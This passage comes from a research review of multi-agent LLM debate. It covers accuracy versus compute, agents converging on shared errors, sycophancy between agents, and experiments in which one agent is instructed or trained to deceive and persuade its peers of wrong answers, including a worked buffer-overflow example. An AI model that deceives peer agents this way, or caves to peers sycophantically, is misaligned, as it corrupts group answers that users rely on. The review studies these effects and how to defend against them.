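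accuracy = O × s + (1 − O) × r.

Here O is the share of questions on which at least one first answer is right. For those questions, s is the chance that the final answer is right, and for the rest, r is the chance that later steps produce a right answer. Extra agents usually raise O, but this improves accuracy only if the later steps keep the right answers.

An increase in O often doesn't bring a similar increase in accuracy. Giving the workers in the Star design six different reasoning methods raised O from 61.5 to 69.7 percent, but accuracy rose only from 56.4 to 57.8 percent. The questions that gained a right first answer were mostly hard ones, and the manager often chose a different answer on those. Increasing the budget from 3 to 30 calls raised accuracy by up to 17 points on arithmetic but by no more than about 4 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, whatever the design.

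The ranking also changed with the budget. On arithmetic, Proposer-Critic was 2.3 points behind the best of the other designs at 3 calls and 5.7 points ahead at 30. The result of a comparison at one group size may therefore not hold at another.

### When one agent reads for the group

The best equal-budget evidence that communication improves accuracy comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using designs that included mixture-of-agents. In the simplest version of mixture-of-agents, three agents answer independently, and one more model call combines their answers into a final one. Larger versions add layers in which each agent combines the previous layer's answers.

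| Design | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate, four agents, one round | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, three answers and one combining call | 4 | 70.1% |
| Mixture-of-agents, three layers of five and one combining call | 16 | 71.4% |

These were the best vote and the best debate within a budget of about 20 single answers. The vote had stopped improving at around ten samples, so using the rest of the budget would have helped little. With a budget of up to about three single answers, voting was the best choice. The most useful result for a designer is that the four-call version did at least as well as a ten-sample vote with fewer than half the calls. Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could be due to chance. Unlike many newer models, none of these was trained to reason at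 length before answering.

Bertalanic and Fortuna found a larger benefit from having a single agent read the other agents' answers. In the Star design, a manager that read the answers of 29 workers was right 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 45.9 percent for a vote over the same answers. The manager took one more call than the vote. Part of this gain may come from the workers' weak first answers, which were much less accurate than those of a lone agent that checked its work at length.

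The ranking also depends on how researchers measure computation. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time instead of adding up tokens. A model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another, and under their hardware assumptions, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. By that measure, the Qwen debate on GSM-Hard in *The Cost of Consensus* would take about 1.4 times as much computing time as revising alone, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens. Revising alone would still be the better choice because it was more accurate, but where debate does raise accuracy, a raw token count can overstate the extra computation it needs.

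A larger model can also be a better use of computing time than a larger group. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model answering once got 64.3 percent of the questions right. No group of 8-billion-parameter agents got more than 53 percent, even when it used more computing time than the larger model.

A debate about candidate answers may be unnecessary if a single model can choose among them. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models drafted answers to 270 questions. GPT-4o then picked the best draft, either directly or after five agents had defended the drafts in statements, rebuttals and closing arguments. Direct selection used 6,400 tokens and won on 82.5 percent of the questions, while the debate used 15,884 and won on 13.8 percent. But GPT-4o also decided which final answer won, so the test partly measured whether it agreed with its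 own earlier choice. The result is weak evidence about correctness, though it suggests that the debate often moved GPT-4o away from the draft it would otherwise have preferred.

### How many rounds, and how to end them

Another round of debate is worth the extra computation only if it brings new corrections. In the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, debates consistently did best with a single round after the first answers. In Bertalanic and Fortuna's programming test, the first round raised accuracy from 73.6 to 76.1 percent, and the second did not raise it further.

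Their hard questions seem to be an exception, since the second round helped in 11 of the 15 cases and added 1.3 points on average. But nearly all of that gain came from three models on arithmetic, and in those three cases the agents that revised alone were more accurate than the debaters, so the second round probably helped because it gave the agents another attempt.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of rounds from one to ten in discussions among three agents. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell slightly with more rounds, apart from a jump at the tenth. Adding agents raised it slightly. The agents in these discussions spoke in turn, and later speakers tended to refine the first speaker's answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points when all the agents first answered alone and then saw only each other's latest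 solutions, as in the debates described earlier.

The study mainly examined the rule that ends a discussion. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers, so these results don't measure voting without discussion. Under the consensus rules, the discussion ended as soon as enough agents agreed. The table gives the averages for Llama 3 8B. They exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases, often because agents voted for every option.

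| Benchmark | One answer | Discussion, then a vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. The advice about knowledge has some support, but consensus also took fewer rounds, averaging 1.4 compared with 3.4 for voting. This makes it unclear whether consensus did better because agents checked each other's facts or because they stopped before further discussion did harm.

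The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks is weaker. The largest gap, on MuSR, arose partly because the small model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, and the gap disappeared with Llama 3 70B. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus rules performed practically equally. With the larger model, discussion beat a single answer in only a few cases.

### More votes or more checks

A group can also spend its budget on checking answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured when this pays if the same model writes and checks the solutions. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

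S × (1 + λV),

measured in solutions. With λ = 2, four solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 260 votes. Studies that compare methods at the same number of solutions ignore this, and by that measure checking looks very efficient. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, 32 checks per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions.

Voting was more accurate than checking when both used the same small or medium amount of compute. Checking needed eight times as much compute to match it. Voting's accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions, and checking beat its best result by 3.8 percent, but only with 128 times the compute. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where the right answer may appear too rarely to win a vote. Checking needed much less compute when the model was trained to do it than when it was only prompted to.

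The conclusion wouldn't apply when a program does the checking, as with unit tests, because λ in the formula is then close to zero and the checks use almost none of the model budget. A verifier can't choose a correct answer that no model has proposed, and Singhi and colleagues also found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks as the budget grows.

### Clean accuracy and misleading input

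All these comparisons measure accuracy only in clean runs, without misleading input. Judging robustness also requires measuring accuracy with misleading input, because a false message can affect designs with the same clean accuracy very differently. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, reconsidering alone and full debate were equally accurate, but a deceptive member could influence only the debaters.

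The paper also reports how GPT-4o responds to deliberately wrong messages. The researchers selected cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to sway and told it that its previous answer had been right. It switched to a peer's wrong answer 64.4 percent of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0 percent of the time when it also saw a plausible but false explanation. Both rates are higher than they would be in ordinary debates because of how the cases were selected, but they show how much a message can influence a model. A manager that reads for the whole group and gives the final answer may be just as easy to sway.

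Runs without misleading messages show how much accuracy a group would lose if its members worked separately. On the exam questions in that study, it would lose no measurable accuracy, so there is no trade-off. On Bertalanic and Fortuna's programming tasks, it would lose 2.4 points. Suppose debate were 20 points less accurate than revising alone on tasks containing a deceptive message. With a 2.4-point advantage on the other tasks, debate would be more accurate overall only if fewer than about 11 percent of tasks contained such a message.

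## Whether discussion makes members share the same errors

When an honest member of a group makes a mistake, debate can correct it or spread it to other members. Group accuracy doesn't show which happened, because corrections on some questions can offset newly spread errors on others. It also doesn't show whether the group was divided or unanimous when it got a question wrong. This matters because a unanimous wrong answer looks confirmed, so anyone relying on it lacks the warning that a split vote would give.

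*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and how often all members agreed on a wrong answer, in groups of three copies of a small model. In the debates, the agents answered alone and then read each other's responses for three rounds. In the control, they reconsidered for three rounds but saw only their own previous response. Both conditions take 12 calls per question, while a vote over the first answers takes 3. The 2,400 questions are split equally between knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The table covers questions that have a reference answer and a fixed set of options.

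| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first vote | 88.0% | 77.3% | – |
| Accuracy after debate | 89.2% | 77.8% | – |
| Gain in accuracy | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity after reconsidering alone | 6.6% | 11.8% | – |
| Wrong unanimity after debate | 9.8% | 19.2% | – |
| Increase in wrong unanimity | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |

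Debate made the groups slightly more accurate but much more likely to be wrong together. Llama's overall gain could be due to chance, and its accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 75.7 to 71.6 percent. Debate looks better for Llama when compared with reconsidering alone, which lowered that model's accuracy. For the other two models, the difference in accuracy between debate and reconsidering alone could be due to chance.

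After debate, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8 percent of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8 percent, so about nine in ten of their wrong answers were unanimous. For the Llama groups, the share was 86 percent.

Many of these errors began as an answer shared by two of the three members. When the first majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents giving that wrong answer 76 percent of the time for both Qwen and Llama. When the agents reconsidered alone, this happened 54 percent of the time for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama. Debate mostly strengthened the majority's answer. Among Qwen groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the final answer matched the first majority's in 76 percent of the groups that ended right and the same share of those that ended wrong.

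### How many independent votes remain

Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters each group was worth, using the same formula as Kohli's study of nine judges. For three agents, the number is

3/(1 + 2r),

where r is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. The number falls from three when r is 0 to one when r is 1, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 3/2.8, or about 1.07 votes.

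On a subset of 600 questions, the debates continued for twelve rounds and took more than 35 calls per question. Where the agents had disagreed at first, the three debaters' final votes were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, depending on the model. The votes of agents that reconsidered alone were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

The figures for reconsidering alone would be lower on a typical set of questions, because these questions were chosen for initial disagreement among the agents. That choice leaves out questions where all the agents made the same mistake from the start, so the remaining errors look more independent. On all questions with reference answers, three rounds of debate left 1.07 votes for each model, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 for reconsidering alone. Debate therefore still left fewer votes, but the gap was smaller than on the selected questions.

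When the number of effective votes is low, a final vote can no longer correct many errors, and users can infer very little from the agents' agreement. The agents may still usually be right, since a group that always converged on the right answer would also count as one voter.

Debate can also make agents agree less. In *The Cost of Consensus*, an average of 73.0 percent of Qwen agents gave the most common answer to GSM-Hard problems after revising alone, compared with 83.5 percent after debate. For Ministral, debate reduced the share from 55.2 to 42.3 percent. Its agents abandoned right answers 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' responses, but they scattered over different wrong answers. The longer prompt seems to have disrupted their calculations. On exam questions, Ministral's agents agreed about equally often whether they debated or revised alone.

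### How a peer's message changes an answer

When debaters change their answers, they usually explain why. Batra and colleagues tested whether the explanation led to the change by cutting off these responses before the first word of reasoning and making the model choose an option immediately. In debate, this choice matched the eventual new answer in 65.4 percent of changes for Qwen, 52.4 percent for Llama and 48.5 percent for Gemma. When agents changed their answers while reconsidering alone, the figures were 22.3, 35.4 and 12.6 percent.

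So in roughly half to two thirds of the changes, reading the other agents' messages was enough to produce the new answer before any reasoning was written. Adding neutral filler text before the forced choice did not remove the gap for Qwen. Adding the model's reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap from 43.0 to 4.6 points, but about two thirds of that reduction came from a rise in the control figure, which makes this second test hard to interpret.

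An agent that changes its answer immediately can still have a good reason, because the model processes the peer's argument while reading it. Showing Qwen only a peer's final answer multiplied its odds of preferring that answer to its own by 1.8, while showing it only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. But the explanation an agent writes after changing its answer is poor evidence that it checked the argument. A reader of the transcript may see three separate justifications when two of the agents simply adopted the third one's answer.

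How a message's author is described also affects how persuasive the message is. In another test, a peer was described as either a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of preferring the peer's answer by 1.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

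Giving more weight to a track record than to a title is sensible, but the agents could not check the record. A designer who tells agents how reliable their peers are should therefore use measured results, because a mistaken description would make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### Right answers abandoned for wrong ones

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compares votes before and after two rounds of debate for ten groups of three agents. Some groups used copies of one model, and others mixed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are large. For example, the accuracy of the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on exam questions.

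Discussion did help some mixed groups. The score of a group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on the same exam questions. The scores of groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than one point on every benchmark.

Across the experiments, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. This suggests social pressure, though question difficulty may explain part of it. An agent with the right answer is more often alone on hard questions, where it might also change its answer if it reconsidered without seeing the other agents' answers.

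The researchers then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't clearly reduce how often the agents abandoned right answers, and in many cases they did so more often. The prompt against conformity in Free-MAD also added little accuracy. If reading a message is often enough to change an agent's answer, telling the agent to aim for correctness may not help it judge that message any better.

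### Sycophancy between honest agents

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In a debate, the same tendency can lead agents to echo each other. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) uses prompts to vary agents' sycophancy over eight levels, from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy.

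In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern of yielding in base models from four families, which had not yet been trained on human ratings. A common explanation for yielding is that this training rewards agreeable answers, but the training reduced yielding somewhat, so omitting it would not be a remedy.

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how agreement with a mistaken user spreads through a group. A user endorsed a wrong answer to an exam question, and six Qwen and Llama models of different sizes discussed over five rounds whether the user was right. Without further help, the models became less accurate during the discussion. In other runs, each model also saw a ranking of its peers by how often they had given in to mistaken users in an earlier test. With these rankings, the final majority was 10.5 points more accurate, and the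 smaller Llama models had less influence on the others.

The rankings add little computation to each discussion because the researchers compute them once, beforehand. However, the user was wrong on every question in the test, so a group that always contradicted the user would have scored 100 percent. Warning agents about peers that side with the user could only help here. If users were sometimes right, the same warning might lead agents to reject correct answers. The experiment also measured deference to the user, so it doesn't show how well the rankings would limit deference among agents when the user takes no position.

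Wu and colleagues address what they call blind conformity, in which members of a minority abandon their own reasoning to match the majority. Their trained controller, which chooses the peers each agent reads, works from the similarity of the agents' conclusions and reasoning. In a group of V agents, an agent's uncertainty is

V/(V + E),

where E is the sum of its similarity scores with its peers, each between 0 and 1. In a group of five, an agent with a similarity of 0.9 to each of its four peers has an uncertainty of 5/8.6, or 0.58. If the similarities are only 0.5, its uncertainty is 5/7, or 0.71.

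This measure rates agents as more certain as they grow more alike, even if they are converging on the same mistake. The controller has to learn, from questions with known answers, when similarity is a good sign and when to cut a link. Its good results in mathematics suggest it can learn this, but a group working on unfamiliar questions might need a different policy.

### Debates that changed few positions

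Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that agents changed their choices much less. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether university education matters more for boys than for girls. The groups used several GPT-5.6 models, alone or together with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Depending on the type of group, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of the agents' final choices matched their first ones.

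The instructions changed the agents' written replies much more than their choice of answer. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with a peer's message in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 percent for agents told to test each position critically. An agent could accept an objection to one of its reasons and still keep its answer.

Qian's results differ from those of Batra and colleagues partly because Qian counts every choice, while their figure of 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes covers only questions on which agents disagreed at first. Qian's agents largely agreed from the start and had little reason to switch. Even without instructions about tone, they reported strong agreement in 64.7 to 92.4 percent of replies.

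A lack of disagreement doesn't fully explain this. Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of its peer's message. The peer changed its choice in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in the ordinary debates. Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its earlier reasoning lower after the forced objection (5.5 out of 7) than after neutral filler text (6.8), but it usually kept its answer.

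The type of question can't be the main reason, though it may matter because an argument about values can rarely prove a position wrong in the way a calculation can. Debate made Batra and colleagues' Qwen agents unanimous more often than reconsidering alone did, and the increase was larger on moral dilemmas (37 points) and policy questions (34 points) than on questions about academic subjects (20 points).

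Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. Qian's agents were newer, mostly larger, and reasoned before they answered, while Batra and colleagues used models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. The small changes in the GPT-4o-mini groups are also consistent with stronger models being harder to sway. The procedures differed too. Qian's agents replied to a particular message and gave their own position alongside the reply, while the debaters in the other study had to give an updated answer in each round. Separating these causes would require an experiment that gave both sets of models the same questions and instructions.

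The survey questions have no right answers, so Qian's results can't show whether agents that kept their positions were resisting bad arguments or ignoring good ones. Agents that never change their answers won't spread a mistake, but they also won't correct one they all made before the discussion.

### When to stop a debate

Many debates stop when the agents agree, on the assumption that agreement settles the question. How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how the agents reached it. Suppose three agents answer questions with two options, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If all three agree in round 0, their answer is right 93 percent of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right 70 percent of the time. If the third agent then joins the majority regardless of whether it is right, the group becomes unanimous, but its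 answer is still right only 70 percent of the time.

Discussion makes agreement more informative only if the dissenter joins right majorities more often than wrong ones. If it joins 90 percent of right majorities and 45 percent of wrong ones, the resulting unanimous answer is right 82 percent of the time, up from 70 percent before the dissenter joined. This is still well below the 93 percent for three agents who agreed before discussion.

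Continuing a discussion until everyone agrees doesn't make the group's answer reliable. In Batra and colleagues' study, 94 to 99 percent of the groups that started divided were unanimous after twelve rounds. On the questions with reference answers, 40 to 57 percent of such groups had agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 9 to 21 percent of groups whose members reconsidered alone. These figures are imprecise because they come from only about 45 groups per model.

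The extra rounds also use a lot of computation. Between the sixth and eleventh rounds, agreement changed by about half a point while the debaters wrote some eight million tokens. In 70 to 90 percent of groups, depending on the model, no agent changed its answer after the first round of debate. Stopping early is therefore a reasonable way to save computation, as long as the group's agreement isn't reported as proof that its answer is correct.

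Waiting for consensus can also take more computation when agents are sycophantic. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang found in *CONSENSAGENT* that sycophancy between agents leads to additional rounds before they agree. This could happen, for example, if two agents adopt each other's answers at the same time and so still disagree.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called balance to detect sudden agreement. It compares the largest fall in disagreement in a single round with the total fall, and is also lower when disagreement repeatedly rises and falls. If disagreement falls from 1.2 to 0.2 in one round and then stays there, balance is 0. If it goes from 1.2 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the largest fall is 0.4 out of a total of 1.0, and balance is 0.6.

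A low balance score is a reason to look more closely, but a group can also score low because an obvious correction persuaded everyone at once. The measure is less useful for very small groups. When three agents split two to one, only one has to switch for them all to agree, so their balance is 0 even if the switch followed a careful argument.

A simpler precaution is to keep the answers from round 0 and treat any question on which they differed as unsettled, even if the agents later agree. The group can then use its remaining budget to get evidence from outside the discussion, such as a program that tests the answer or new samples from agents that haven't read the debate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. Checking each of those once would add an average of about 0.2 calls per question to the five-call vote, while a round of debate on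 every question would add five. The precaution misses errors that all the agents shared in round 0, because their answers to those questions didn't differ.

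## What one deceptive member does to a debate

In a plain vote, a deceptive member controls only its own vote, but in a debate it can argue for its wrong answer in every round and change how the honest members vote.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, measured how one deceptive member affects a debate among three copies of the same model. They gave one copy a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The copies answered alone, revised their answers twice and then voted, with the deceptive copy's vote included. The questions covered common misconceptions, general exam subjects, medicine and law. Group accuracy was generally 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates among honest copies.

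Part of that loss would occur without any discussion. If three independent members are each right 70 percent of the time, replacing one with a member that is always wrong lowers a plain vote's accuracy by 29 points. The next table isolates the effect of the discussion by showing how many points the group's accuracy changes from round 0 to the last round of debates with a deceptive member, whose vote counts in both rounds.

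| Model | Misconceptions | General exams | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

GPT-4o resisted the deceptive member best, and on all four sets its honest agents agreed with that member less often at the end of the debate than at the start. Each set had only 100 questions, so the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the other models' losses are too large and too consistent to be explained that way.

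In a group of three, the deceptive member has to persuade only one other agent to win a majority vote. One question was why C programs are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Both honest GPT-3.5 agents correctly answered that some of the language's standard functions don't check the length of a text. The deceptive member blamed a missing check on external memory. After one exchange, an honest agent decided that this explanation was more general and switched to it, which gave the wrong answer two of the three votes.

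When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debates about misconceptions to as many as nine rounds, agents that had adopted the wrong answer didn't return to the right one. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell over the rounds by a similar proportion. Adding honest agents takes much more computation, and although it reduces the deceptive agent's share of the vote, it doesn't stop that agent from persuading the others. Warning the honest agents that a peer might be deceptive helped most models, but not all.

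### An outsider that helps or harms

Anyone who adds an outside model to a group has to decide whether to trust it. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* compares groups of three identical models with groups in which an outside model, either honest or deceptive, replaces one of the three. In the first test, the identical models are copies of Llama-3.1-70B and the outside model is the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Each agent answers 262 hard competition mathematics problems alone, then revises each answer four times, so a group makes 15 calls per problem. A similar test uses GPT-4.1 with the same outside model, and another uses a one-billion-parameter Llama model with the slightly larger Gemma-2B on school mathematics.

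The study's main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of honest members' answer changes that end in a wrong answer. It covers only the first revision and counts a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful. The final accuracies in the table are averages over the honest members that run the original model, so they exclude the outsider's answers.

| Original model | Measure | No outsider | Honest outsider | Deceptive outsider |
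|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| | Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful-revision rate | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| | Final accuracy | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | Harmful-revision rate | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
| | Final accuracy | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The Llama-70B agents' final accuracy roughly halved with the deceptive outsider, but their harmful-revision rate barely changed from the 89 percent measured without it. This rate is the share of answer changes that were harmful, so it doesn't reflect how often agents change their answers. In the first revision, the Llama agents changed 12.3 percent of their answers without an outsider and 44.2 percent with the deceptive one. Harmful revisions therefore rose from 11.0 to 39.8 percent of all answers.

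The Llama agents changed 42.2 percent of their answers when the outsider was honest, almost as many as when it was deceptive, but this time most of the changes were corrections. A group that learns a lot from a stronger member can therefore also be badly misled if that member is deceptive.

### How likely deception has to be before an outsider isn't worth adding

Let q be the chance that the outsider is deceptive. Compared with a group without an outsider, an honest one brings a bonus and a deceptive one a penalty. The expected gain from adding it is

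(1 − q) × bonus − q × penalty,

which is positive as long as q is below

bonus/(bonus + penalty).

For Llama-70B, the honest outsider lowers the harmful-revision rate by 53.9 points and the deceptive one raises it by 0.9. Adding an outsider therefore lowers the expected rate unless the chance of deception exceeds 53.9/54.8, or 98 percent. The honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29.3 points and the deceptive one lowers it by 20.0, so the break-even chance for accuracy is 29.3/49.3, or 59 percent. At a 75 percent chance of deception, adding the outsider would lower the expected harmful-revision rate, but it would also lower expected final accuracy by almost eight points.

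Accuracy after each round gives a further set of break-even points.

| Original model | Harmful-revision rate | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 78% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 1B | 76% | 54% | 34% |

For two of the three models, adding the outsider is much safer if the debate stops after one round. The Llama-70B agents gained 26.0 points with the honest outsider in the first round and only 1.3 more in the next three. With the deceptive outsider, they lost 9.5 points in the first round and another 12.4 afterwards. Stopping after one round would have kept nearly all of the benefit and avoided more than half of the harm, with 6 calls instead of 15.

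The 96 percent for GPT-4.1 is less reassuring than it looks, because it rests on a penalty of 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and doesn't count the deceptive member's own vote. If the three members vote at the end, the right answer wins only when both GPT-4.1 agents give it. The calculation also gives equal weight to losing a right answer and gaining one. If a new error does more damage than a missed correction, the acceptable chance of deception is lower.

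#### Asking the outsider alone

Asking a stronger outsider directly takes far fewer tokens than debating with it. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b alone solves 80.2 percent of the hard problems, more than the Llama agents solve after debating with it. Across nine pairings with a stronger outsider, the debates used a median of 62 times as many tokens as one call to the outsider. Even the best round of the debate, chosen afterwards, beat the outsider's single answer in only three of the nine pairings.

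Asking the outsider alone gives no protection if it is deceptive. If a deceptive outsider is always wrong when asked alone, then for Llama-70B, asking only the outsider is the most accurate choice on average when the chance of deception is below about 29 percent. Between 29 and 59 percent, a debate that includes the outsider is better, and above 59 percent it is better to leave the outsider out. Few people would knowingly use a model with a 29 percent chance of being deceptive, so the debate would rarely be worth its 15 calls. This assumes that the designer knows which model is stronger, and it compares the outsider's accuracy with that of the average Llama member, not with a vote.

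### When a deceptive member is already in the group

An honest member running a different model can also limit the damage a deceptive member does. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* tests this by making one of the three copies deceptive and then replacing one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. It measures the damage by the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which at least one honest member ends with a wrong answer, counting only questions on which all of them start with the right one.

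| Original model and questions | All copies honest | One deceptive copy | One deceptive copy, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement lowers the flip rate in all three cases and requires no extra calls. The honest members in the last column are one Llama agent and the outsider, a stronger model that probably abandons fewer right answers, so the fall from 31 to 6 percent doesn't mean that the remaining Llama agent became five times as hard to mislead. On the science questions, the honest members' accuracy after the first round rose only from 69.1 to 70.2 percent.

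In mathematics, the honest GPT-4.1 agents ended with 1,173 right answers whether or not the third copy was deceptive, but individual results changed in both directions. In 78 cases, an agent was right at the end of the clean debate and wrong at the end of the debate with the deceptive copy, and in another 78 the reverse happened. Some agents abandon right answers even in a clean debate, and the deceptive copy's presence sometimes stopped them from doing so.

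### Whether a better argument does more harm

Results conflict on whether skilled arguments mislead a debate more than clumsy ones, so a designer who expects clumsy deception may underestimate skilled deception. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, a deceptive copy of GPT-4.1 sent messages at four levels, from a bare wrong answer to a long false derivation. The flip rates were 7.5, 5.4, 5.8 and 10.0 percent, with no clear trend. Each level had only 100 problems, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

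Amayuelas and colleagues found that, on the questions about misconceptions, more persuasive arguments increased GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points and turned GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5.0. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* used questions on which GPT-4o was easy to sway, and likewise found that an explanation made the model more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. Even reasoning that gave no real support for the answer raised the rate from 64 to 78 percent, while a confident assertion alone made almost no difference.

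The type of question probably explains much of the difference, since an agent can check a false mathematical derivation more easily than a false claim about a popular misconception.

All these deceptive members were only instructed to deceive. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that a member trained to deceive does more harm than an instructed one, and that training the honest members against it removes most of the effect.

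### Whether stronger models resist better

GPT-4o lost the least accuracy in the 2024 tests and GPT-4.1 lost almost none in 2026, which suggests that stronger models are harder to mislead. But with the deceptive outsider in the debate, the Llama-70B agents lost 20.0 points and the far smaller Llama 1B agents lost only 6.9. Nilayam and colleagues attribute this to the gap in ability between the outsider and the members it tries to persuade. On the hard problems, the outsider, gpt-oss-120b, was 36 points more accurate than Llama-70B but only 4 points more accurate than GPT-4.1.

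They tested nine pairings and compared the honest members' first-round loss of right answers with the loss in a debate among copies. The loss was larger by an average of 0.4 points when the deceptive outsider was the weaker model and 10.2 points when it was the stronger one. An honest outsider likewise raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points if it was weaker and 9.6 if it was stronger. Some of the pairings share models and questions, so the nine results aren't independent evidence.

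The gap in ability predicts the harm after one round better than the harm at the end. On questions that require combining several facts, two Gemma-3-12B agents debated with a deceptive Qwen-7B that was about 11 points less accurate than them. It had no clear effect in the first round, but by the fourth it had lowered their accuracy by 4.5 points. A deceptive copy of Gemma, with no advantage in ability, lowered it by 9.5 points. A deceptive agent can make up for a lack of ability through repetition, which is another reason to keep debates short.

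Adding a more capable outsider can still be worthwhile despite the risk that it is deceptive. Nilayam and colleagues also paired Qwen-7B agents with two outsiders on the hard mathematics problems. After four rounds, an honest Gemma-3-12B had raised the agents' accuracy by 11.1 points and an honest gpt-oss-120b by 21.4. The deceptive versions lowered it by 7.9 and 6.2 points, although Gemma followed its deceptive instructions only 69 percent of the time. On these figures, adding the outsider raises expected accuracy if the chance that it is deceptive is below about 58 percent for Gemma and 77 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

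#### Size, certainty and stubbornness

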